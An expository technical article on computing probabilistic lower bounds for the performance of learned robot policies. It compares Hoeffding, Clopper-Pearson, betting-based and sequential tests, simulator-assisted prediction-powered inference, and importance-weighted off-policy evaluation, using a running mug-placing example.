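# Sample efficiency versus computational tractability in probabilistic performance bounds for learned robot policies

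## What a performance bound promises and what it costs

A probabilistic performance bound is a limit on how badly a robot's policy performs, given with the confidence that the limit holds. A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose actions from its observations, and a learned policy is produced by a training algorithm rather than written by a programmer. A typical bound is a success rate of at least 0.63, with 95% confidence. Some bounds instead limit how far the policy falls short of the best possible one.

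Engineers want a performance bound before they run a policy on a robot. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, give the example of a manufacturing robot, where a poor policy may slow production, damage the robot or injure people nearby. A prediction of good average performance does not settle whether to run the policy, since the prediction may be far off. Robot data are also scarce. Methods that make the most of scarce data can require more computation than a real task permits, while methods that process the data once need little computation but often give a lower bound too low to inform the decision.

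### The quantity to bound

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a mug from a table and set it upright in a dish rack within 100 steps. At each step, its policy chooses a motor command.

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (where the arm's joints, the gripper and the mug are), actions (the motor commands), transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after an action, including the states in which the mug slips), a reward for each step, and a discount factor gamma between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the mug task the reward can be 1 at the step when the mug first stands in the rack, which also ends the run, and 0 at every other step. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

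$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

With gamma at 1, a success returns 1 and a failure returns 0. With gamma at 0.99, a success at the hundredth step returns about 0.37, so faster successes have higher returns.

The same policy can succeed on one run and fail on the next, because the mug starts in a slightly different place or the grip lands a few millimetres off. The return is therefore random, and the quantity to bound is its average over all the runs that could occur, the expected return. When each run scores 1 or 0, that is the success rate, which Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, describe as the dominant measure in experiments on physical robots. (They would like researchers to report more than that, including how the failures came about.)

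A real robot arm receives camera images and joint readings but has no direct access to the state. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) note in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that their results still hold when observations replace states, provided the policy chooses each action using only the current observation.

### What the 95% refers to

Write ρ for the policy's expected return, D for the data and L(D) for the lower bound that a method computes from them. The method delivers a lower bound with confidence level 1 − δ if

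$$\Pr\big(\rho \ge L(D)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

In this expression, D is random, while the policy's expected return is fixed but unknown. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reports that people often get this wrong and gives the example of an executive who asks a researcher for a 95% lower bound on a new policy's performance. The researcher computes 0.8. It would be a mistake to report that the policy's performance is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because once the data are in, that statement is either true or false. The researcher can say that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound, meaning that the procedure that produced it, over many repetitions with fresh data, gives a number below the true value at least 95% of the time. In Bayesian methods that learn an unknown reward function from demonstrations, the probability applies to the reward function instead, so a reader has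 to check what each percentage refers to.

A bound's coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which it holds. Coverage alone is easy to achieve. A method that always answered "at least 0" for the mug task would have perfect coverage, but its bound would be vacuous, meaning that it adds nothing to what was known before the first trial. A useful bound is also tight, meaning close to the true value.

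The bounds here are mostly one-sided because someone deciding whether to run a policy worries that it is worse than it looks. A two-sided interval uses part of the permitted error on the possibility that the policy is better than it looks.

### Hoeffding's inequality

The simplest bound with a real guarantee comes from a result that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Suppose n independent scores, each certain to lie between 0 and b, have the same expected value. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the scores,

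$$\text{expected value} \;\ge\; \text{average score} - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The subtracted term is the margin. For the mug task, b is 1, and at 95% confidence δ is 0.05, so ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Fifty trials give a margin of √(3.0/100), or about 0.17. If the arm succeeds in 40 of them, the average is 0.80 and the lower bound is 0.63.

| Robot trials | Margin at 95% confidence | Lower bound if 80% succeed |
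|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| 600 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 600. Raising the confidence level has less effect. With 50 trials, going from 95% to 99% widens the margin only from 0.17 to 0.21. Some papers, including *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015), print the formula with ln(2/δ). This is the two-sided form, which for 50 trials has a margin of 0.19 in each direction, and confusing it with the one-sided form is an easy way to misquote a bound.

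The margin is proportional to the range b. If the arm could earn up to 1 point at each of its 100 steps, with gamma at 0.99, its return could reach about 63, and the margin after 50 trials would be 11 points. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, which makes different tasks comparable but leaves the margin the same fraction of the range. The bound becomes useless when the range is much wider than the values that actually occur. In one of their tests, the true value lay between 0 and 1, but a single score could in principle reach the billions because the scores were returns reweighted from another policy's runs. Even with 100,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000.

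Even an ordinary experiment can produce a vacuous bound. Two successes in five trials of the mug task give a lower bound on the success rate of 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15, which rules nothing out because a success rate can't be negative.

### Data, computation and assumptions

Six hundred trials is a lot of data to collect on a robot. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) observe that real-world evaluation is so expensive that users can run only a few trials. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a team at the Toyota Research Institute, a well-equipped laboratory, that runs 50 hardware trials per task, policy and test condition, and 200 in simulation. If each trial of the mug task took two minutes, including the time to put the mug back, 50 trials would take an hour and forty minutes and 600 would take twenty hours, for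 one policy under one set of conditions.

Computing a bound with Hoeffding's inequality takes only an average, a logarithm and a square root. The bootstrap takes more computation. It draws many new data sets from the original one, with replacement, recomputes the estimate on each, and uses a value near the low end of the sorted results as the bound. Two thousand resamples require two thousand estimates, which takes little computation for a plain average but a lot if each estimate requires fitting a new model of how the arm and the mug move. Bayesian reward inference can require far more computation than the bootstrap.

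The assumptions behind a performance bound are easy to overlook. Hoeffding's inequality holds however the scores are distributed, provided they are bounded and independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials may be correlated through shared setups, shared operators or continuous operation. Suppose the 50 mug trials come from five sessions of ten and, as an extreme case, the day's lighting and camera position decide the outcome of a whole session. The engineer then has only five independent results, and the valid margin is 0.55 instead of 0.17.

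The policy must also be fixed before the trials begin. An engineer who tests ten policies and reports the bound for the best one has ten chances to be misled. If each bound independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 40%. The guarantee also covers only the conditions of the trials, so it does not extend to a kitchen with different mugs.

Thomas separates exact methods from approximate ones. An exact method keeps the error rate at or below δ whenever the task fits the model. An approximate method adds an assumption that may be false, such as that averages follow a normal distribution. Its error rate is only roughly δ, but it gives a tighter bound from the same data. For 40 successes in 50 trials, the normal approximation subtracts 1.645 standard errors, about 0.09, and gives a lower bound of 0.71, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.63. The approximation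 fails when all 50 trials succeed, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the lower bound is 1.00, which would mean that the policy never fails.

The exact method errs toward caution instead. If the arm's true success rate is 0.80, the Hoeffding lower bound from 50 trials exceeds this rate only when 49 or 50 of them succeed, which happens about once in 5,000 experiments. The engineer asked for no worse than once in 20, and the much greater protection makes the bound looser.

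Thomas measured the same contrast on a harder distribution, one with a long upper tail like that of reweighted returns. He computed 95% lower bounds from samples of between 5 and 2,000 values and repeated this a million times. The exact inequalities produced no errors. Student's t-test, which relies on approximate normality, had an error rate below the permitted 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. The error rate of a refined bootstrap stayed slightly above 5%. Hanna and colleagues call bootstrap bounds "semi-safe" for this reason, but accept them because exact bounds need much more data. Jiang and Li likewise remark that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that people use normal approximations instead. Approximate bounds are reasonable for ranking policies in a laboratory, but they are harder to justify when a person stands next to the robot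 arm, unless someone has checked their coverage on a similar task.

### What authors mean by "intractable"

In this literature, "intractable" can refer to the amount of data a bound requires as well as the amount of computation. When Hanna and colleagues write that "exact bounds are intractable for many domains", they mean that the bounds require too much data. The exact bound they set out to improve on, from Thomas and colleagues, takes a single pass over the samples, which can be done on an ordinary laptop. But it requires so many runs that Hanna and colleagues rule it out for data-scarce settings such as robotics.

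In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) call Bayesian reward learning "computationally intractable" for complex control problems. The obstacle is mainly computing time, because the usual method tests a long series of candidate reward functions and has to solve the whole task again for each one. They estimate that training a policy for a complex visual task takes several hours or even days. At three hours each, 10,000 candidates would take more than three years. They also point out that without a model of the task, each solution requires new interaction with the environment, so the method can need many samples as well as long computation.

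Both usages are judgements about what is practical, and they change with the application. They differ from the formal usage in complexity theory, where a proof that a problem is NP-hard applies to every algorithm for it. In his 2015 dissertation, Thomas listed as his main contribution the argument that bounds from historical data are "actually tractable", and he too was referring to the amount of data needed. One of his test cases was advertising on a website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. The mug arm takes two minutes a run, so it would need about 139 days without a break to produce 100,000 runs.

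Scott Niekum, then at the University of Texas at Austin, raised this concern about robotics in talks between 2019 and 2021. In *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, he observed that high-confidence methods had succeeded where good models and plentiful data exist, but that robotics remained a hard case. His 2019 slides define safety as correctness plus confidence, meaning that the robot meets a performance standard and there is a probabilistic guarantee that it does. They place formal verification, which requires a perfect model, at one end of a spectrum and popular learning algorithms, which come with no guarantee, at the other. Hoeffding-style bounds sit between the two, labeled "sample inefficient".

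One slide reports that a Bayesian bound for policies learned from demonstrations is four orders of magnitude more data-efficient. A later version of the slides, which cites work from 2021, adds "but computationally intractable" to the same line. The bound reduced the amount of data needed but increased the amount of computation.

How much work a bound takes depends on the data. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any independent, bounded scores whose average estimates the quantity of interest. Trials of the policy itself supply such scores directly. Runs of a different policy supply them only after reweighting, which can greatly increase the range b. Human demonstrations usually carry no scores, so someone must first infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Anyone producing a bound for the mug arm, or judging one from a supplier, therefore starts by checking whether the data are trials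 of this policy, logs of another, or only demonstrations.

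## Bounding a policy from its own robot trials

Trials of the policy itself are the simplest data for a performance bound. When each trial is recorded only as a success or failure, even the tightest valid bounds take almost no computation. The computation becomes significant when trials are scored with partial credit or the engineer wants to stop testing early, and large when simulated runs replace some of the real ones.

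### Successes and failures

Suppose the mug arm succeeds in 45 of 50 trials. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of 0.90 − 0.17 = 0.73. The inequality holds for any scores between 0 and 1, so it doesn't use the fact that every score here is exactly 0 or 1. With such scores, the number of successes in independent trials follows a binomial distribution, and a computer can calculate its probabilities exactly for any supposed success rate p.

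The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, uses those probabilities. It is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of exactly 5%:

$$\sum_{k=45}^{50}\binom{50}{k}p^k(1-p)^{50-k}=0.05.$$

At p = 0.80 the sum is 0.048, and at p = 0.801 it is about 0.05, so the lower bound is 0.80. A policy with a true rate of 0.73 would produce 45 or more successes in only about 0.3% of experiments. Hoeffding's inequality therefore does not exclude many success rates that the data make very unlikely.

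| Successes in 50 trials | Hoeffding lower bound | Clopper-Pearson lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 45 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

When 90% of trials succeed, Clopper-Pearson needs 50 trials to establish a success rate of at least 0.80, while Hoeffding's inequality needs 150. The gap is widest for very reliable policies. If the arm never fails, Clopper-Pearson needs 59 trials to establish a success rate of at least 0.95, while Hoeffding's inequality needs 600. Clopper-Pearson takes more computation because it finds the bound by repeatedly halving the range of possible success rates, but twenty halvings give six digits in a fraction of a second. There is therefore no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality on success counts.

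Vincent and colleagues use a bound slightly tighter than the Clopper-Pearson bound, which usually fails in fewer than the permitted 5% of experiments because success counts are whole numbers. Their bound adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count before solving a similar equation. This brings the error rate to exactly 5%, and no other valid lower bound underestimates the success rate by less on average. For 45 successes in 50 trials, the result lies between 0.801 and 0.826, depending on the random number. However, two engineers with identical data can report different bounds, and redrawing the number until it is favourable breaks the guarantee.

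They also give a method, more useful in practice, for predicting how loose the bound will be before any trial is run. They measure looseness by the shortage, the amount by which the bound falls below the true success rate. The average shortage depends on the unknown true rate, so they find the rate at which it is largest. This takes substantial computation because each average is an integral, every point of the integral needs its own root search, and there may be several local maxima. They rewrite the average as a function of two variables that rises with one and falls with the other, which lets a global search discard whole ranges of values and certify the maximum. An engineer can use the result to choose the smallest number of trials that gives the required tightness.

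### Graded scores

A success rate does not distinguish between kinds of failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy which always completes 90% of a task and one which never moves both have a success rate of zero.

Suppose the engineer divides the mug task into five stages (reaching the mug, grasping it, lifting it, carrying it to the rack and setting it upright) and scores each trial by the share of stages the arm completes. Over 50 trials, a half-trained policy scores 0.2 in 10 trials, 0.4 in 20 and 0.6 in 20. Its success rate is 0, but its average score is 0.44.

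An exact calculation like Clopper and Pearson's takes much more computation when each trial has more than two possible scores. Fifty trials have 51 possible tallies when scored as success or failure, about 3.5 million on the six-point mug scale, and about 75 billion on an eleven-point scale. Fienberg and colleagues proposed a bound in 1977 that handles scores from a finite list of values, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of values. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, call it computationally intractable for that reason.

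Several cheaper methods give valid bounds for graded scores:

| Method | 95% lower bound on the average score | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.27 | an average |
| Maurer and Pontil | 0.21 | an average and a variance |
| Envelope around the distribution function | 0.34 | sorting the scores |
| Betting, with a fixed stake of 1 | 0.37 | one multiplication per trial and candidate value |
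| Betting, with a fixed stake of 2 | 0.39 | the same |

Maurer and Pontil's 2009 inequality accounts for how much the scores vary. Its margin is wide here because it includes a term that is large in small samples. With 500 trials and the same mix of scores, its margin would be 0.035, compared with 0.055 for Hoeffding's.

The envelope method starts from the distribution function, which gives the probability that a trial scores at or below each value. With 50 trials, we can be 95% confident that the true function is at most 0.17 above the observed one at every score. The lowest average within this limit comes from changing the scores of the best 17% of trials to 0. In the example those trials scored 0.6, so the average falls by 0.17 × 0.6, or about 0.10. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts the full 0.17, as if those trials had scored 1. T. W. Anderson published a bound of this kind in 1969, and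 it is never looser than Hoeffding's at the usual confidence levels.

Vincent and colleagues use a tightened envelope for graded scores because it bounds the entire distribution as well as the average. In the example, 20% of the trials scored 0.2 or less, and the envelope bounds the true share at 37%. A policy with a good average can still have many very poor runs, and this figure would reveal them.

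Phan and colleagues improve on Anderson's bound by simulating what the unknown distribution function could look like. They describe an upper bound on the mean, and an engineer gets a lower bound by applying it to the points lost in each trial. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw as many random numbers between 0 and 1 as there were trials, and sort them. They stand for the unknown heights of the distribution function at the sorted scores.
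2. Combine these heights with a set of scores to form a staircase-shaped distribution, and compute its mean.
3. Repeat the second step for every possible set of scores that ranks no higher than the observed one, under a ranking rule fixed in advance, and keep the largest mean.
4. Repeat everything with fresh random numbers, and take the 95th percentile of the results as the bound.

In symbols, if the sorted scores are z₁ to zₙ, the sorted random numbers are u₁ to uₙ and the highest possible score is s, the mean in the second step is

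$$m(z,u)=s-\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\,(z_{i+1}-z_i),\qquad z_{n+1}=s.$$

Phan and colleagues prove that the bound holds at any sample size for every distribution with a known range, and that with a suitable ranking rule it is never looser than Anderson's. For scores of 0 and 1 it matches the Clopper-Pearson bound. The third step takes the most computation. If the ranking rule is a weighted sum of the sorted scores, this step becomes a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) with one unknown per trial. Ten thousand random draws then require solving ten thousand linear programs. For 50 robot trials, this still takes little time compared with running the robot. They also mention a 2005 bound by Gaffke that is remarkably tight and efficient to compute, but nobody had proved that it guarantees coverage.

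Waudby-Smith and Ramdas derive a tight bound differently, from an imaginary betting game. To test a candidate value m for the average score, the engineer starts with one unit of money. Before each trial, the engineer chooses a stake λ ≥ 0, and after the trial the money is multiplied by 1 + λ(x − m), where x is the score. The stake may depend on earlier scores but not on the coming one, and it must be small enough that the money cannot become negative. If the true average is m or lower, the money cannot grow on average, however the stakes are chosen. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, the engineer can reject m with 95% confidence. The lower bound is the smallest candidate that is not rejected.

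With m = 0.3 and a stake of 2, a score of 0.2 multiplies the engineer's money by 0.8, a score of 0.4 by 1.2 and a score of 0.6 by 1.6. After the 50 mug trials the engineer would have about 50,000 units, far more than the 20 needed to rule out 0.3. The same test rules out m = 0.386 but not 0.387. Testing 1,000 candidate values of m on 50 trials takes 50,000 multiplications, and this number grows only linearly with the number of trials.

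### Stopping when the result looks good

All the fixed-sample bounds above assume that the engineer chose the number of trials in advance. According to Vincent and colleagues, running trials until enough of them succeed is one of the practices that invalidate their bounds. They recommend writing down a test plan before the first trial.

Suppose the mug arm's true success rate is exactly 0.80, and the engineer computes the Clopper-Pearson bound after every trial and stops as soon as it exceeds 0.80. The engineer would stop after 14 successes in a row, or with one failure in 22 trials, two in 30, three in 37, four in 44 or five in 50. At each of these trial counts, taken alone, the chance that the bound wrongly exceeds 0.80 is below 5%, but the chance that this happens at least once within 50 trials is about 12%. With no limit on the number of trials, the engineer would be certain to get a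 false bound eventually.

Dividing the permitted error among planned checks avoids the problem. An engineer who plans five checks can compute each bound at 99% confidence, and 45 successes in 50 trials then give a bound of 0.76 instead of 0.80. With the betting bound, the engineer can check after every trial and stop at any time without planning ahead, because Ville's theorem limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20.

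### Comparing two policies

Engineers often want to know whether a new policy is better than the current one, not how good it is. Both success rates are then unknown, and stopping early is even more tempting because the observed difference fluctuates as results arrive. Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, assumes a fixed number of trials. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) ran it on simulated data after every new pair of trials, and the rate of false findings exceeded the permitted 5%.

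STEP, a method for comparing two policies, calculates a complete stopping rule before the first trial. The engineer chooses the permitted error and the largest number of trials per policy. After n trials of each policy, the rule depends only on how many times each has succeeded, which gives (n + 1)² possible tallies. For each n in turn, a program calculates how likely each tally is if the two policies are equally good, the hardest case to tell apart from a real improvement. It does this for about 100 possible values of their shared success rate. It then solves a linear program that marks as many tallies as possible as "stop, the new policy is better", while keeping the total chance of a false finding within the share of the permitted error allowed so far. The experiments spread the permitted error evenly over the trials.

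The programs have to run in order, since stopping at one tally changes which tallies can occur later. They also grow quickly, from 2,601 tallies at 50 trials to 251,001 at 500. A rule for up to 500 trials covers about 42 million tallies before compression. But standard software can solve the programs, and this is all done before the experiment starts. During the experiment, the engineer only looks up the current tally.

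Snyder, Hancock and colleagues applied the rule to trials on real robot arms:

| Comparison | Success rates in the full data | Trials per policy before STEP stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late versions of one policy | 56% and 92% of 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% of 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, more and less clutter | 59% and 68% of 100 | undecided |
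| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different policies | 68% and 76% of 100 | undecided |

Planning for 500 trials instead of 50 delayed the decision only slightly, to 23 trials for the towel and 13 for the spill. Setting a high maximum therefore adds few trials when the difference between policies is large. Small differences take many trials to detect with any method. If the true rates in the first carrot comparison were 59% and 68%, even an ideal test designed for those exact rates would need about 400 trials per policy for a 75% chance of reaching a decision.

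STEP works only for success or failure. For graded scores, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues turn the betting game into a comparison called N-SCORE. After each pair of trials, one per policy, the money changes by a factor of

$$1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}),$$

where the r's are the two scores and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1. If the new policy scored 0.8 and the old one 0.4 every time, a stake of 1 would multiply the money by 1.4 per pair, and it would pass 20 after nine pairs. The method chooses each stake by estimating the distributions of the two scores from earlier trials. It needs no table in advance and no maximum number of trials.

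The paper states its guarantee as a limit on the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better. Ville's theorem supports a different guarantee, which is that if the new policy is no better, the test declares it better in at most 5% of repeated comparisons.

N-SCORE's reported saving of up to 70% comes from replaying existing data on five simulated household tasks, with 200 runs per task for each of two policies. Another five tasks, on real robots, had 50 runs per policy. A task that ends without a decision is counted as using all its trials.

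| Data | Trials in the fixed plan | STEP, success or failure | Betting by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, graded | N-SCORE, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 2,000 | 1,280 | 604 | 598 |
| Real robot | 500 | 376 | 260 | 286 |

On the real robots, N-SCORE cut the number of trials by 43%. The older betting method did about as well in both rows, so most of the gain came from the graded scores and early stopping rather than the new way of choosing stakes. In a simulated fruit-separating task, STEP needed 77 trials per policy to tell the success rates apart, while N-SCORE needed 18 to tell the graded scores apart. The two methods were comparing different things, since a policy can get further through a task on average without finishing it more often. An engineer who cares only about finished tasks still has to bound the success rate.

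N-SCORE's stakes helped more in harder comparisons. N-SCORE needed 1,419 trials in total to rank four policies on public real-robot data with continuous scores. The older betting method used 1,881 and still could not separate two of the policies.

In the same paper, STEP needed 95 trials on average on artificial success-or-failure data, while N-SCORE needed about 118. Solving STEP's linear programs in advance therefore reduced the number of trials by roughly a fifth. That computation is worthwhile for a robot that takes two minutes per trial, since it saves about 45 minutes.

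### Simulated trials in place of real ones

A simulator can run the mug task thousands of times overnight, but its results can be badly wrong. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports a case from AutoEval, a system for automated robot testing, in which one policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 trials on the real arm. More simulated trials would have narrowed the interval around the simulated success rate without bringing it closer to the real one.

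Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements and remains valid when the predictions are wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots. For the mug arm, it would work like this:

1. Draw 760 situations (a mug and a starting position) from the range the arm will face, and run the policy in a simulated copy of each.
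2. Pick 60 of the situations at random and run the policy on the real arm in those as well.
3. For each of the 60, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference is an estimate of the simulator's error.
4. Add this average difference to the average simulated score over all 760 situations.
5. Compute a confidence interval around the result.

If the simulated average is 0.70 and the real scores are on average 0.13 lower than their simulated counterparts, the estimate is 0.57. With n paired situations, N additional ones, real scores Y and simulated scores f, the estimate is

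$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

The fifth step depends on a good interval method. Badithela and colleagues write the estimate as an average over all 760 situations, which means multiplying each of the 60 differences by 760/60, or about 12.7. Individual terms can then range from about −12 to 13. Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 1.1 for a score that cannot exceed 1. The researchers instead use the betting interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, whose width depends much more on the terms' actual variation than on their possible range.

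The researchers tested the method on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. In one experiment, they measured how well a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. They averaged graded scores from five trials at different starting positions for each real object, and from 100 runs for its simulated copy. The experiment used 60 of these pairs, for a total of 300 real trials. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers estimated that this took over a quarter fewer real trials than reaching the same width with real trials alone.

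A second experiment used π0, a general-purpose policy that the researchers fine-tuned on seven objects. Each paired unit was a single real trial, the correlation was 0.59, and about 2,100 additional simulated scores reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%. When the researchers restricted the test to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

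A constant error in the simulator, such as scoring every object 0.2 too high, does no harm because the third step measures it and the fourth removes it. The method stops helping when the simulator scores some objects too high and others too low, because the differences between real and simulated scores then vary more than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary by the same amount, simulation helps only if their correlation exceeds 0.5. Below that, the interval is still valid but wider than one from the real trials alone. Badithela and colleagues therefore also offer a hedged version that reserves a quarter of the permitted error for an interval from real trials only.

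Adding simulated runs narrows the interval only up to a point, because the average difference is still estimated from 60 real measurements. In one check with up to 50,000 simulated scores, the interval stopped shrinking noticeably after about 5,000.

The guarantee assumes that the paired and the additional situations come from the same distribution. The experiments met this assumption only approximately, because the additional objects came from a library of virtual models that the researchers filtered to resemble the real ones. To build the simulator, the researchers also had to generate a 3D model of each real object from a photograph, match the cameras and the table, scan the background and tune the lighting. A saving of 20% on 60 trials may not justify that work for one policy, but it could if the same simulator is used for many.

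Learned world models could reduce the effort. A world model is a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see after each action, so a policy can run inside it without a hand-built simulation. Research on using world models for evaluation grew quickly in 2026 and mostly aimed to match real outcomes. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses agreement between predicted and real success rates as its central measure. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports the correlation between simulated and real success rates for three policies on 17 tasks. Neither measure is a confidence bound, and predicted success rates can correlate strongly with real ones even when every prediction is too high.

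*DreamTrue* (2026) found this kind of optimism in earlier world models, which tended to show a task as completed after the gripper had missed the object. According to the line fitted to their predictions, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed 27% of the time. Such overestimates are the dangerous errors for a lower bound. Additional training cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, though the error was measured against a conventional simulator rather than a robot.

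*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) attaches statistical guarantees to a world model using conformal prediction, which sets error limits from past prediction errors. Its robot experiment covers 192 single-step predictions from 15 runs of a Franka arm. The limits apply to the error in predicting the next camera image and cannot easily be converted into a limit on the success rate of a whole task. Prediction-powered inference is a more direct way to limit that rate, because its formula works with predictions from any source. An engineer could replace the simulator with a world model and keep the paired real trials. Badithela and colleagues suggest, as future work, measuring how well such paired results correlate.

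### How many trials robot papers report

Most published experiments use far fewer trials than would be ideal for these methods. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* examined 113 papers on robot hands that learn. Of the 89 that tested on a real robot, 19 do not report the number of trials. Among the 39 that report real trials per task or condition, the median is 15 and the most common number is 10.

Even the exact Clopper-Pearson bound is loose with only 10 or 15 trials. Its lower bound on the success rate is 0.49 for 8 successes in 10 trials, 0.56 for 12 in 15, and only 0.74 for 10 in 10.

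The survey proposes about 100 real trials to report one success rate to within 10 percentage points, and 57 matched pairs to detect a difference of 20 points between two policies. Comparing two policies on three tasks under its full plan would take 942 trials, or about 16 hours at one minute each, not counting repairs and scoring. Nobody has run the plan on a robot hand. Automation may make this many trials more practical. AutoEval completed about 850 trials in 24 hours with three human interventions, although it used a simple gripper and recorded only success or failure.

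## Bounding a policy from another policy's logs

A robot already in use produces data without extra trials. Suppose the mug arm has worked for months under an old policy, and a log records the observations, commands and outcome of every run. Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's expected return from such logs, so an engineer can judge the new policy before running it. Researchers call the old policy the behaviour policy and the new one the evaluation policy.

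The standard method reweights the logged runs and takes very little computation. But it can require an enormous number of runs, because the weights can grow exponentially with the number of decisions in a run.

### Reweighting the logged runs

Suppose the old policy grasps the mug by the handle or the rim with equal probability, while the new policy chooses the handle 90% of the time. Both policies use the same controller for the rest of the motion. The log holds 500 runs, in which 225 of 250 handle grasps and 125 of 250 rim grasps succeeded, so the old policy's observed success rate is 0.70.

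The new policy would use the handle 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as often as the old one, and the rim 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as often. Multiplying each run's score by the matching ratio and averaging gives an estimate for the new policy:

$$\frac{225\times1.8+125\times0.2}{500}=0.86.$$

The ratio is the run's importance weight. When a run contains many decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios at each step. The probability of a whole run also depends on how the arm and the mug move, but those probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel:

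$$w=\frac{\Pr(\text{run under }\pi_e)}{\Pr(\text{run under }\pi_b)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here π_e is the evaluation policy, π_b is the behaviour policy, and a_t and s_t are the action and state at step t. The engineer needs only the two policies' action probabilities, not a model of the task.

The weighted return wR is an unbiased estimate, which means that its average over all possible logged runs equals the new policy's expected return ρ:

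$$\sum_{\text{runs}}\Pr(\text{run under }\pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(\text{run under }\pi_e)}{\Pr(\text{run under }\pi_b)}\,R=\sum_{\text{runs}}\Pr(\text{run under }\pi_e)\,R=\rho.$$

This works only if the old policy has some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the old policy had always grasped the rim, every weight would be 0.1 and the estimate would be about 0.05, because the log would contain no handle grasps. When returns cannot be negative, the missing runs could only have added to the total, so the error is always downward. Thomas and colleagues use this to show that their lower bounds remain valid even when the log lacks some of the new policy's actions, though they become looser.

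Weighted returns are independent, and their expected value is the new policy's expected return, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them. In the grasping example they range from 0 to 1.8, and 500 logged runs give a lower bound of 0.86 − 0.10 = 0.76, with 95% confidence over repeated draws of the log. Fifty trials of the new policy with the same success rate would give a lower bound of 0.69, so the logs give a tighter bound here.

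As with robot trials, the policy must be fixed in advance, so an engineer who trains it on the logs has to set some runs aside for the bound.

### How fast the weights grow

The grasping example has one random decision per run. Suppose instead that the old policy flips a coin to choose between two commands at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always chooses the first command. The ratio at each step is 2 if the old policy chose the first command and 0 if it chose the second. A run with the first command at every step has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, and all other runs have a weight of 0. Only about one run in a million has a nonzero weight, so a log of 100,000 runs has a 9% chance of containing at least one.

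*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) also points out that data from a uniformly random policy can contain the information needed to evaluate any policy, yet importance weighting on that data has exponentially large variance when the evaluation policy is deterministic.

At ten control steps per second, 20 steps take two seconds and the mug task's 100 steps take ten. A ratio of 2 at every step gives a weight of about 10³⁰ after 100 steps. A ratio of 1.1 gives about 14,000 after 100 steps and 7 × 10²⁴ after a minute (600 steps).

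These are the largest weights, while the average weight stays at 1. Most runs therefore have tiny weights, and the estimate depends on a few rare runs with large ones. The effective sample size measures how much information is lost as a result. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the number of samples from the evaluation policy that would be as informative as the log. It is roughly the number of logged runs divided by the average squared weight.

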